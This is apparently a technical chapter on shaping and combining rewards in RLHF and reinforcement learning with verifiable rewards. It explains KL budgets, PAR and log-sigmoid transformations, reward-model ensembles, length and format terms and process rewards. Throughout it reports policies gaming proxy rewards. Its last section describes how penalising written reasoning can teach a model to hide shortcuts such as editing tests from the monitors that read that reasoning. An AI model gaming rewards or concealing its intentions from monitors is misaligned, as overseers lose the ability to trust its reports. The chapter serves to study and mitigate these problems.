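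Proxy reward is a better scale than KL for comparing methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, PPO and best-of-*n* looked much more alike than they did when plotted against KL, though PPO started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and reached a higher peak gold reward. This suggests a test that takes little compute and can be run before PPO. The practitioner applies best-of-*n* to the reference model, scores the selected responses with a held-back reward model, and notes the proxy reward at which the held-back model's scores start to fall. The proxy reward at that point, but not the KL divergence, can serve as a rough warning level for PPO.

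All these curves come from learned reward models, but DPO produces a similar rise and fall without a separate reward model. The case for a tight KL limit is weaker with verifiable rewards. *DAPO* drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning may have to move far from its starting point. The RLHF Book shows a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, also without a penalty. The reward climbed over about a million episodes while the divergence rose and then fluctuated, a shape Lambert calls healthy.

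## Rescaling and bounding the score of a learned reward model

A KL budget limits how far the policy moves, but the reward determines which responses gain probability. Many developers therefore transform a reward model's score before training on it. Some of these transformations are equivalent to changing the KL coefficient β, while others change which policy is best.

### What a transformation does to the optimum

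At the reward-tilted optimum, each response's probability is proportional to π_ref exp(*r*/β). Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies all these terms and the normaliser *Z* by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Rescaling the scores only changes the effective β. For example, dividing them by 4 at β = 0.05 gives the same optimum as leaving them unchanged and raising β to 0.2.

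A nonlinear transformation changes the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, which no choice of β can reproduce in general. In the three-response example, capping the score at 1 gives the correct answer B and the confident wrong answer C the same reward. At β = 0.25, the optimum puts 0.041 on A, 0.927 on B and 0.032 on C, at a divergence of 1.00 nats. The mean gold reward is 0.90, compared with −0.30 without the cap and 0.50 at the best β for the original scores. C is still 29 times less likely than B, as it was under the reference model. But any cap above 1 would leave C with a higher reward than B, and a cap of 2 would change nothing, so the developer has to know roughly where the scores stop being reliable.

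None of this matters for best-of-*n* sampling with a single reward model, because any increasing transformation leaves the same response on top.

### The potential-based shaping theorem

Reinforcement learning has an older result about which additions to a reward are harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied tasks in which an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward at each step. They proved that the optimal policies stay the same if the added term for a step from state *s* to state *s′* has the form

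$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Without further assumptions about the task, adding any other term to the reward may make a worse policy optimal.

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the theorem with a bicycle. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal makes a forward step worth +2 and a backward step −1, so the rider can keep gaining 1 point per round trip by stepping forward and back. A potential that rises by 3 at each position towards the goal gives the same bonus for a forward step but subtracts it for a backward step, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did before shaping. In a 1998 experiment with a similar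 bonus, a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

The theorem carries over to text. In the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt and the tokens so far as the state and the next token as the action, and report that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. Over a response of *T* tokens, the added terms sum to

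$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials between the first and last states cancel, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If finished responses have a potential of zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. This term depends only on the prompt, so it also leaves the KL-regularised optimum unchanged.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the advantages if the critic is exact. As Klassen notes, the value of a state and the value of each action in it both fall by Φ(*s*), so the difference between them stays the same. Shaping can still help by giving the critic an easier function to learn. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for some learning algorithms shaping has the same effect as starting from different value estimates.

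The guarantee does not cover most reward shaping for language models. Yang and colleagues list terms for response length, format, style and readability, which usually add different amounts to the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Applying a curve to the final score also usually changes the two scores by different amounts. The guarantee covers ABC's token-level rewards only if they still add up to the original score.

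For a learned reward model, the guarantee would be of limited use. It preserves the optimal policy for the proxy reward, which is the policy developers are trying to avoid. It also doesn't cover how a finite training run behaves. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) describes a bonus for varied solutions that preserves the optimal policy, but the method still caps the bonus and applies it only to correct responses, to keep the policy from becoming more varied at the expense of the task.

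### The transformations in use

In the table, μ and *s* are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, and *r*_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt, usually one the reference model generated.

| Transformation | Reward used in training | Effect on the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Standardising | (*r* − μ)/*s* | Same as multiplying β by *s* |
| Clipping | *r*, limited to between μ − *s* and μ + *s* | Ties all responses beyond either limit |
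| Min-max scaling | (*r* − *r*_min)/(*r*_max − *r*_min) | Same as multiplying β by the range |
| Subtracting a reference score | *r* − *r*_ref | None |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(*r* − *r*_ref) | Shrinks gaps above the reference |
| Preference as Reward (PAR) | σ(*r* − *r*_ref) | Shrinks gaps far from the reference on both sides |

Standardising and min-max scaling are linear at any given moment, but their running statistics change as the policy improves. The effective β therefore drifts during training even though the configured β stays fixed.

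Subtracting a reference score matters mainly when the result then goes through a nonlinear function such as a sigmoid. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so the scores for one prompt might run from 8 to 10. Without centring, a sigmoid would map them all to between 0.9997 and 1, leaving almost no difference in reward for the policy to learn from.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived the log-sigmoid from a definition of what training should achieve. They call a response good if it would beat the reference response. The target is then the reference model's distribution over responses, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule this is proportional to π_ref(*y* | *x*) P(good | *x*, *y*), and an exponent of 1/β adjusts the strength of the selection:

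$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x, y)^{1/\beta}$$

Matching this to the reward-tilted optimum shows that the training reward should be log P(good | *x*, *y*). Under the Bradley-Terry model, this reward equals log σ(*r* − *r*_ref).

In their example, one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by 1.01. A reward model is unlikely to make such fine distinctions reliably, so a tenfold shift would mostly amplify noise.

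PAR, which Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leaves out the logarithm. Its reward is the predicted probability that the response beats the reference response, averaged over the reference responses if there are several.

| Centred score | PAR reward | Slope of PAR | Log-sigmoid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.002 | −6.002 |
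| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.693 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | −0.127 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | −0.002 |

Raising the score from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the PAR reward, while raising it from 2 to 6 adds only 0.12. The PAR and log-sigmoid curves flatten similarly at high scores but differ at low ones. Improving a very poor response from −6 to −4 adds 1.98 to the log-sigmoid reward but only 0.016 to the PAR reward.

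The slope also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. When two responses have similar scores, PAR multiplies the gap between their scores by the slope, which has the same effect as keeping the raw score and dividing β by the slope. The effective coefficient is 4β at a centred score of 0, about 10β at 2 and about 400β at 6. Switching to PAR without changing β therefore strengthens the KL penalty everywhere, and most where the scores are highest.

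Wang and colleagues avoided this complication by training with many values of β and comparing policies at equal KL divergence. They used PPO on a small PaLM 2 model, with reward models of 220 million parameters for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, the reference score was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. At every KL divergence, the log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than the raw score, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 judge. It also produced fewer list-style answers and fewer recommendations to consult a professional, two habits that training on the raw score encouraged. Centring alone made no difference, as the theory predicts, and the log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw score.

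The log-sigmoid also changes the effect of adding two rewards. Suppose one response beats its references 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on that sum favours neither. The sum of the log-sigmoids favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1, because it is the log-probability of being good on both counts if the two judgements are independent.

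### How PAR performed

Fu and colleagues propose that a shaped reward should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off. They tested these principles by running PPO on Gemma2-2B with about 33,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward model chose the better response in about 70% of test pairs. After each policy had trained for one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a statistical correction for response length.

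| Reward used in PPO | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no PPO | 50.0% | 899 |
| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Standardising | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

A win rate of 0.1% means that the policy has broken down. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one policy trained on unshaped scores produced phrases about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and celestial gardens. A developer watching the outputs would have stopped such a run much earlier. The table therefore reflects how well the methods withstand long training more than the best policy each could produce. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the choice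 of stopping point matters less.

The KL penalty in these runs was also weak (β = 0.005). In separate runs with unshaped scores, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. A fixed ceiling on the score had a similar effect. Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises with the scores.

Min-max scaling came within four points of PAR although it is linear. If the scores span a range of 20, dividing by that range has the same effect as raising β from 0.005 to 0.1. Standardising is also linear, but it strengthens the penalty much less because a standard deviation is much smaller than a range. This suggests that a large part of the gap between the unshaped score and PAR comes from a stronger effective KL penalty. The log-sigmoid's poor result may likewise come from a weaker effective penalty, since its slope is steeper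 than PAR's and Wang and colleagues had adjusted β to suit it.

The shape of the curve also seems to matter. In a second pass through the data, the win rate fell under min-max scaling but stayed high under PAR. Centred curves performed better than uncentred ones, and one reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten. With a sigmoid shifted to the right, which starts flat and then rises abruptly, the policy learned slowly at first and hacked the reward later.

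### Less hacking or a steadier critic?

Fu and colleagues give two reasons for PAR's success. The first is that very high scores are unreliable. The predicted probability of beating the reference tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 0.8, but did so poorly above that. PAR reduces the incentive to raise the probability further, but only gradually, since its slope at 0.8 is still 64% of its maximum.

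The second reason is that large rewards make the critic's predictions harder to learn, and a poor critic produces erratic advantages. Fu and colleagues support this with a theorem that bounds the variance of the return, the total reward still to come, by 1/(1 − γ)². With their γ of 0.999, the bound is one million, which is too loose to be informative. A simpler and better argument is that PAR's reward arrives once per response and lies between 0 and 1, so the variance of that reward alone can't exceed 0.25.

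Further experiments help separate the two explanations. Fu and colleagues trained four models on Anthropic's helpfulness data with PPO, GRPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older method that has a critic but no clipping. With unshaped scores, PPO on Gemma2-9B raised the proxy reward for a while, but then the proxy reward collapsed and the win rate fell to zero. Reward hacking cannot explain this, because it raises the proxy reward by definition. Llama 3.1 8B also collapsed under PPO, and both Gemma models collapsed under A2C. PAR prevented all these collapses. No model collapsed under GRPO, which has no critic. These results fit the critic explanation, although Qwen3-4B-Base remained stable under both PPO and A2C without shaping.

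PAR's advantage was smaller under GRPO but did not always disappear. On Llama, the win rate with unshaped scores fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while the proxy reward kept rising, so over-optimisation occurred even without a critic. With PAR, the win rate ended near 0.62. On Qwen, unshaped scores did slightly better, at 0.84 against 0.81 for PAR.

GRPO does not isolate the critic's effect, however, because it also divides each reward by the group's standard deviation. This division cancels any linear rescaling and can undo the flattening of the reward curve. For example, four responses with centred scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 have PAR rewards between 0.993 and 1.000, but their advantages after the division are −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. The best response is still reinforced substantially, even though its PAR reward is barely higher than the others. The smaller gain under GRPO could therefore reflect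 the missing critic, the cancelled rescaling or both. The evidence is strongest that PAR prevents collapses in methods with a critic, while the evidence that it reduces hacking independently of the critic comes mainly from one model. A better test would keep the critic and compare PAR with unshaped scores at equal KL divergence.

Rounding the scores to a few levels works better with GRPO's division, since responses with equal rewards have no difference to magnify. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that reward models give different scores to equally good answers. For the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", one popular reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, a wrong answer. The paper's method scores each response repeatedly with random parts of the reward model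 switched off, and uses the spread of the results to decide which responses belong on the same level. In tests on instruction following and mathematics, it was never significantly worse than the raw score and often much better. Rounding cannot correct an error as large as the one in Farah's score, though.

### Combining several reward models

Every transformation so far treats two responses with the same score alike, even if one deserves it and the other doesn't. An ensemble adds information by scoring each response with several reward models. If the models disagree, at least one is wrong, and a cautious developer can lower the reward.

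Suppose the correct answer B scores 1.0 with each of three reward models, while the wrong answer C scores 2.9, 0.6 and 0.1. C's mean is 1.2, so the mean still ranks C first. Its minimum is 0.1 and its mean minus the standard deviation is about 0, so either would rank B first. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also notes that one badly mistaken model can pull the mean upwards, and defines a score that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. Minimums and medians require the models' scores to have comparable zero points, so Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small penalty to reward-model training that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

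Eisenstein and colleagues also tested how much the members of an ensemble need to differ. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch with different random seeds, at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining chose different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time. For summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-*n* with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%, and one whose members differed in pretraining reached 90%. Combining the members' scores with more cautious rules instead of the mean made little difference, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

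Ensembles require more compute than a single reward model because every member has to score every response. *WARM* (2024) instead averages the weights of several reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than a single model. Averaging works because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually stay close enough for a blend of their weights to perform well. In *WARM*, a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, weight averaging reached a length-controlled win rate of 60.7%, but this declined in the second pass through the data. The method's main weakness is that it requires reward models with shared pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found have less varied errors.

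Even the more varied ensembles failed when all members made the same mistake. In the helpfulness experiment, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, compared with roughly 50% of responses after PPO against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure with four language models from different developers as judges. Averaging their verdicts made the reward smoother, but with long training the reward still rose while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

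Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much averaging can help. If *J* models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of such models is worth more than 2. The bound on how much best-of-*n* can overstate quality shrinks with the square root of this number, so the five models lower it by only 23%.

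Disagreement between the models reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose every model overrates confident answers by one point. The scores would be the same if confident answers really were one point better, so no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Detecting a shared error requires further assumptions or an outside measure of quality, such as a program that checks answers, that doesn't have the same error.

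## Adding format, length and process terms to a verifiable reward

A program that checks answers provides an external measure of correctness, which an ensemble of reward models lacks, but it checks only the final result. Developers usually add reward terms for what the program doesn't check, such as the format of the answer, the length of the response, the language of the reasoning and the soundness of each step.

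Another reason for adding terms is that a right-or-wrong reward often provides no signal. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the policy gets each step right 90% of the time. Then 12% of its responses are correct, and about 35% of GRPO groups of eight contain no correct response. At 40 steps, 1.5% of responses are correct and 89% of groups contain none. An added term still lets the policy learn from those groups, but it is then the only part of the reward that distinguishes one response from another. Yang and colleagues warn that each added term also gives the policy something else to exploit.

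### Format, length and language

The simplest format reward is a second check:

$$R_{\text{format}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ has every required field in the right order} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A format reward makes the answer easy to extract and lets other software run the model's tool calls. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on tool calling with a correctness reward and a format reward. Under GRPO, the share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 5% to 76%. However, a policy can earn the format reward without solving the task.

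A format reward can also be graded. The Indian education company PhysicsWallah trained a model to answer students' exam questions, and found that with an accuracy reward alone it often gave the right answer with hardly any explanation. Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Aryabhata 2*, describe the remedy, which multiplies accuracy by two factors. The first depends on the length of the final answer. It is 0 below 100 characters, 0.6 from 100, 0.8 from 250 and 1 from 500. The second depends on ρ, the final answer's share of the whole output:

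$$S_{\text{ratio}}(\rho) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\rho}{0.3},\ \frac{1-\rho}{0.3}\right)$$

This factor is 1 when the answer takes up 30% to 70% of the output, and it falls towards 0 on either side.

A correct output of 2,000 characters with a 400-character answer earns 0.8 × 0.67 = 0.53. Lengthening the answer to 600 characters and shortening the reasoning to match earns the full 1, even if the extra 200 characters explain nothing.

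Length terms usually push the other way, since long reasoning costs compute. DAPO's penalty covers only the last stretch before the maximum length *L*, where responses risk being cut off before they reach an answer. With a buffer of *B* tokens, the added term is

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L - B \\ \dfrac{(L - B) - |y|}{B} & L - B < |y| \le L \\ -1 & |y| > L \end{cases}$$

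DAPO used *L* = 20,480 and *B* = 4,096, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. Since DAPO gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, a correct response at the limit scores 0, which is still higher than the score of any wrong response.

Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a length reward that compares responses within a group. Each response gets a score that runs from 0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest:

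$$s_i = 0.5 - \frac{|y_i| - \min_j |y_j|}{\max_j |y_j| - \min_j |y_j|}, \qquad R_{\text{length}}(y_i) = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } y_i \text{ is correct} \\ \min(0, s_i) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A short wrong answer therefore earns no bonus, though a long wrong answer still loses points.

The shortest response in a group may be short because it is wrong, which makes it a poor target. Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, use the shortest correct response instead. Their reward is

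$$r(y_i) = a \cdot \mathbb{1}[y_i \text{ correct}] - b\,\big||y_i| - \ell^*\big|$$

where ℓ\* is the length of the shortest correct response, or the group's average length if no response is correct. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.001, a correct response 2,000 tokens longer than the target earns the same as a wrong one of exactly the target length.

On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, this cut the length of solutions to mathematics problems by 62% on average and raised accuracy by 7 points. On tasks unlike the training data, length fell just as much and accuracy hardly changed. The accuracy gain is uncertain because Yi and colleagues generated only one response per problem. The share of the reasoning spent on verification and self-correction also fell by 14 points, which may remove useful checks. Training collapsed within 100 steps in a variant that changed only the groups with no correct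 response and used each group's shortest response as the target.

A discount factor γ below 1 would favour short responses without a separate length term. At γ = 0.9999, a reward of 1 at the end of a response, discounted to the start, is worth about 0.90 if the response is 1,000 tokens long and 0.37 if it is 10,000. A wrong answer still gets a reward of 0, however short it is. Yang and colleagues note that this option is largely unexplored.

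DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model from 2025, tended to mix languages in its reasoning. Its developers added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the reasoning in the target language}}{\text{all words of the reasoning}}$$

When the target language is English, a language-consistency term gives a reward of 0.9 to reasoning with 180 English words out of 200. DeepSeek reported that the term made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

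### Rewards for intermediate steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so that training can credit the good steps of a failed attempt. Standard reinforcement learning adds up the scores that follow a step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace this sum with a minimum. If *r*ᵢ is the score of step *i* and step *w* has the lowest score, the two versions of the return from step *t* are

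$$G_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i, \qquad G_t^{\min} = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w \end{cases}$$

The difference is easy to see in three invented solutions:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, three steps | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| The same, with four steps restating the problem | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, then 0.9 four times | 6.2 | 0.8 |
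| Wrong, with six harmless steps before the error | 0.9 six times, then −0.7 | 4.7 | −0.7 |

Under the sum, any step with a positive score adds reward, so padding more than doubles the value of the correct solution and lifts the wrong one above it. An extra step can't raise the minimum. (Shaping terms derived from a potential would cancel over the response, but these scores have no such structure.)

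One of the paper's training examples shows the same problem. A wrong solution began with three steps of general thinking, which the process reward model scored highly, followed by six steps of work with several errors. Summing the rewards gave the thinking steps returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and every later step a negative return. The policy could therefore increase its reward by writing general thinking steps without ever reaching a solution. With a smoothed minimum, all nine returns were negative, and the first wrong step had the lowest.

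In experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Training with the minimum score stayed stable for over 200 steps and reached an average of 49.3, compared with 48.3 for a verifiable reward alone.

But around step 270 this policy also started hacking the reward. It wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and the process reward model scored these highly. Taking the minimum step reward doesn't prevent this, because a response with a single harmless step has no bad step to lower its score. Cheng and colleagues limited the hacking by adding a verifiable reward on a tenth of the problems. The average score rose to 53.3, although nearly all of the increase came from a single benchmark, where the score went from 60 to 82.5. In one run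 that used this mixture with doubled process rewards, the policy produced long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five gradient steps.

### Adding the terms or multiplying them

Suppose GRPO samples four responses to a prompt, one for each combination of correctness *C* and format *F*. The table gives the advantage of each response under four reward rules. The gated rule, *C*(1 + *F*)/2, gives a correct answer half a point, plus another half if its format is good, and gives an incorrect answer zero.

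| Response | Sum, *C* + *F* | Weighted, 0.9*C* + 0.1*F* | Product, *C* × *F* | Gated, *C*(1 + *F*)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well formatted | 1.41 | 1.10 | 1.73 | 1.51 |
| Correct, badly formatted | 0 | 0.88 | −0.58 | 0.30 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 0 | −0.88 | −0.58 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | −1.41 | −1.10 | −0.58 | −0.90 |

Every rule favours a correct answer in the right format, but the rules differ on responses that get only one of the two right. The sum gives a correct answer in the wrong format no more reward than a wrong answer in the right format. The product discourages both equally, so the policy learns nothing from finding the correct answer if the format is wrong. The weighted sum and the gated rule both reward the correct answer even in the wrong format.

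The weighted sum can fail on a harder prompt, where all four responses are wrong and only one is well formatted. That response gets a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns this into an advantage of 1.73, exactly what a format weight of 1 would produce, so the weight has no effect. The policy then learns to format wrong answers as strongly as it would learn to solve a problem. Under the gated rule and the product, every advantage in this group is zero. Leaving out the division, as Aryabhata 2 does, would restore the weight's effect and reduce the advantage to 0.075.

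Aryabhata 2 multiplies its reward terms, but the format factor is usually above zero, so a correct answer with mediocre formatting still gets some reward. In this respect, the reward is closer to the gated rule than to a strict product of zeros and ones.

### Normalising the sum or each term

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also hide how many terms a response satisfied. In a group of two responses where one fails both terms, the advantages are −1 and 1 whether the other passes one term (rewards of 0 and 1) or both (rewards of 0 and 2). *Decomposer* (2026) explains that a term that varies a lot can dominate the sum even when the others have substantial weights.

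GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, normalises each term within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}$$

Here *r*ₖ,ᵢ is term *k*'s reward for response *i*, and *w*ₖ is the term's weight. In the two-response group, a response that passes both terms gets an advantage of 2, and a response that passes one gets 1. A second normalisation over the whole batch then keeps these advantages from growing with the number of terms.

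Normalising each term separately also gives more weight to rarer successes. Suppose one response in a group is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and one fails on both terms. GRPO on the summed reward gives each of the first three an advantage of 0.58. GDPO gives 0.73 to the correct response and 0.42 to each of the well formatted ones, because fewer responses were correct than well formatted.

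GDPO cannot separate every tie, though. Liu and colleagues cite a group of three responses in which two pass only the first term and the third passes only the second. They expect GDPO to give non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the two normalised terms are exact opposites, so every advantage is zero.

Normalising each reward term separately, as GDPO does, also penalises rare failures heavily. Suppose that eight responses in a group of 16 are correct and one of those eight exceeds the length limit. GRPO on the summed reward gives that response −0.88, the same as a wrong response within the limit. GDPO gives it −2.87 and the wrong response −0.74, so GDPO can favour a short wrong answer over a correct one that is slightly too long.

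The results mostly favour GDPO. Compared with GRPO on tool calling, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76% to 81%, averaged over five runs. When GRPO omitted the division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format. On mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens, GDPO reduced the share of overlong responses in every comparison, but its accuracy was slightly lower than GRPO's in a few of them.

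Changing when the length reward applied helped more than changing its weight. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, halving the weight barely changed how many responses exceeded the length limit. When only correct responses could earn the length reward, GDPO's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of responses over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

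### When the easier reward takes over

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., October 2026) studies what happens when one reward is easier to earn than another. It starts with a simple model of a choice between two strategies. The first always earns the easy reward and is correct with probability η. The second earns the easy reward with probability η and is correct with probability η + (1 − η)ρ, where ρ measures how manageable the task is.

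With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the easy strategy earns an average reward of 1 + 0.1 = 1.10, while the strategy that pursues correctness earns 0.91 + 0.1 = 1.01. The easy strategy scores 0.09 higher even though it is correct only 10% of the time, compared with 91% for the other strategy. Li and colleagues prove that the average GRPO update leads to the easy strategy from any starting point whenever η and ρ are below 1. The result holds for any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one. Their analysis leaves out the KL penalty, which would weaken the pull toward the easy strategy. At the reward-tilted optimum, a gap of 0.09 multiplies the odds in favor of the easy strategy by 2.5 at β = 0.1, but by about 8,000 at β = 0.01.

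The experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems and on programming. Correctness was always the main reward. In mathematics, the second reward was for a response under 200 tokens or for a negative final answer. Short correct solutions exist, but only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's results on new problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct.

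| Training reward | Solved, with brevity reward | Mean tokens, with brevity reward | Solved, with negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.6% | 497 | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 other | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% |
| Minimum of the two | 21.9% | 9 | 5.1% |
| Each term normalised separately | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% |
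| Gated on correctness | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% |

At a mean length of 9 tokens, the policy had stopped reasoning and was guessing. The small weight worked for the negative-answer reward at this size but not at 1.7 billion parameters, where weights from 0.1 to 0.5 all led to nearly 100% negative answers. Taking the minimum of the two rewards, which equals their product when both are 0 or 1, also failed. It gave no credit for long correct solutions, so it reinforced only lucky short guesses.

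The gated rule, shown in the earlier table, kept most of the accuracy and shortened responses by 44%. It also worked in programming, where the second reward was for either fast programs or programs that exited almost immediately. When the reward was for exiting almost immediately, the smaller model trained with the equal sum solved no problems, and 98% of its programs quit within 3 milliseconds. Tests on Llama models and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave similar results.

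These second rewards were deliberately harsh. Even after training on correctness alone, 12% of the 4-billion-parameter model's responses were both correct and under 200 tokens. Separate normalisation did much better in the GDPO experiments, probably because correct solutions could fit within the 4,000-token limit. A mild length limit may therefore be safe without a gate, but a developer can't be sure before training.

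If it isn't obvious which reward should control the gate, Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that moves the policy least, measured by reverse KL per token. This method picked correctness in every test, since the other rewards moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far. With a verifiable reward, the developer normally knows which reward to choose without these training runs. The gate doesn't protect against errors in the correctness check.

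### Penalties that teach concealment

Developers also have to choose which part of the model's output a penalty should depend on. To discourage shortcuts such as editing the tests, they could penalise the model for mentioning them in its written reasoning. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which light pressure on a model's reasoning sometimes helped, but heavy penalties led the model to hide its intentions behind harmless-looking text. A heavy penalty would therefore seem successful to anyone who checked only the reasoning.

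A calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, a shortcut always passes the check, and the reward drops by 0.8 when the reasoning mentions the shortcut.

| Behaviour | Penalty on the written reasoning | Penalty on the shortcut itself |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 0.2 |

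When the penalty depends on the reasoning, the policy gets the most reward by taking the shortcut and not mentioning it in the reasoning. Penalizing the shortcut itself, for example after a program has checked whether the model edited the tests, gives the honest attempt the highest reward and removes the advantage of hiding the shortcut. But if the check catches only half of the shortcuts, their average reward is 0.6, and the penalty has to exceed 1.2 before the honest attempt gets more reward. Training against an imperfect check can also teach the policy to evade it, but the reasoning then remains available as separate evidence.

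Google avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, and doesn't use the monitors' outputs as a reward, so that the reasoning stays useful for spotting misbehaviour. It explains this policy in the safety report for its October 2026 model, Gemini 4 Argon. Thezvi quotes the report at length in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

Keeping penalties off the reasoning may not keep it informative, since thezvi suggests that indirect pressure could be making models' reasoning harder to monitor. Length terms are one possible source of this pressure. A tight token limit encourages the policy to drop any sentence that doesn't help it reach the answer, including one that explains a shortcut, even though the limit doesn't target such admissions.

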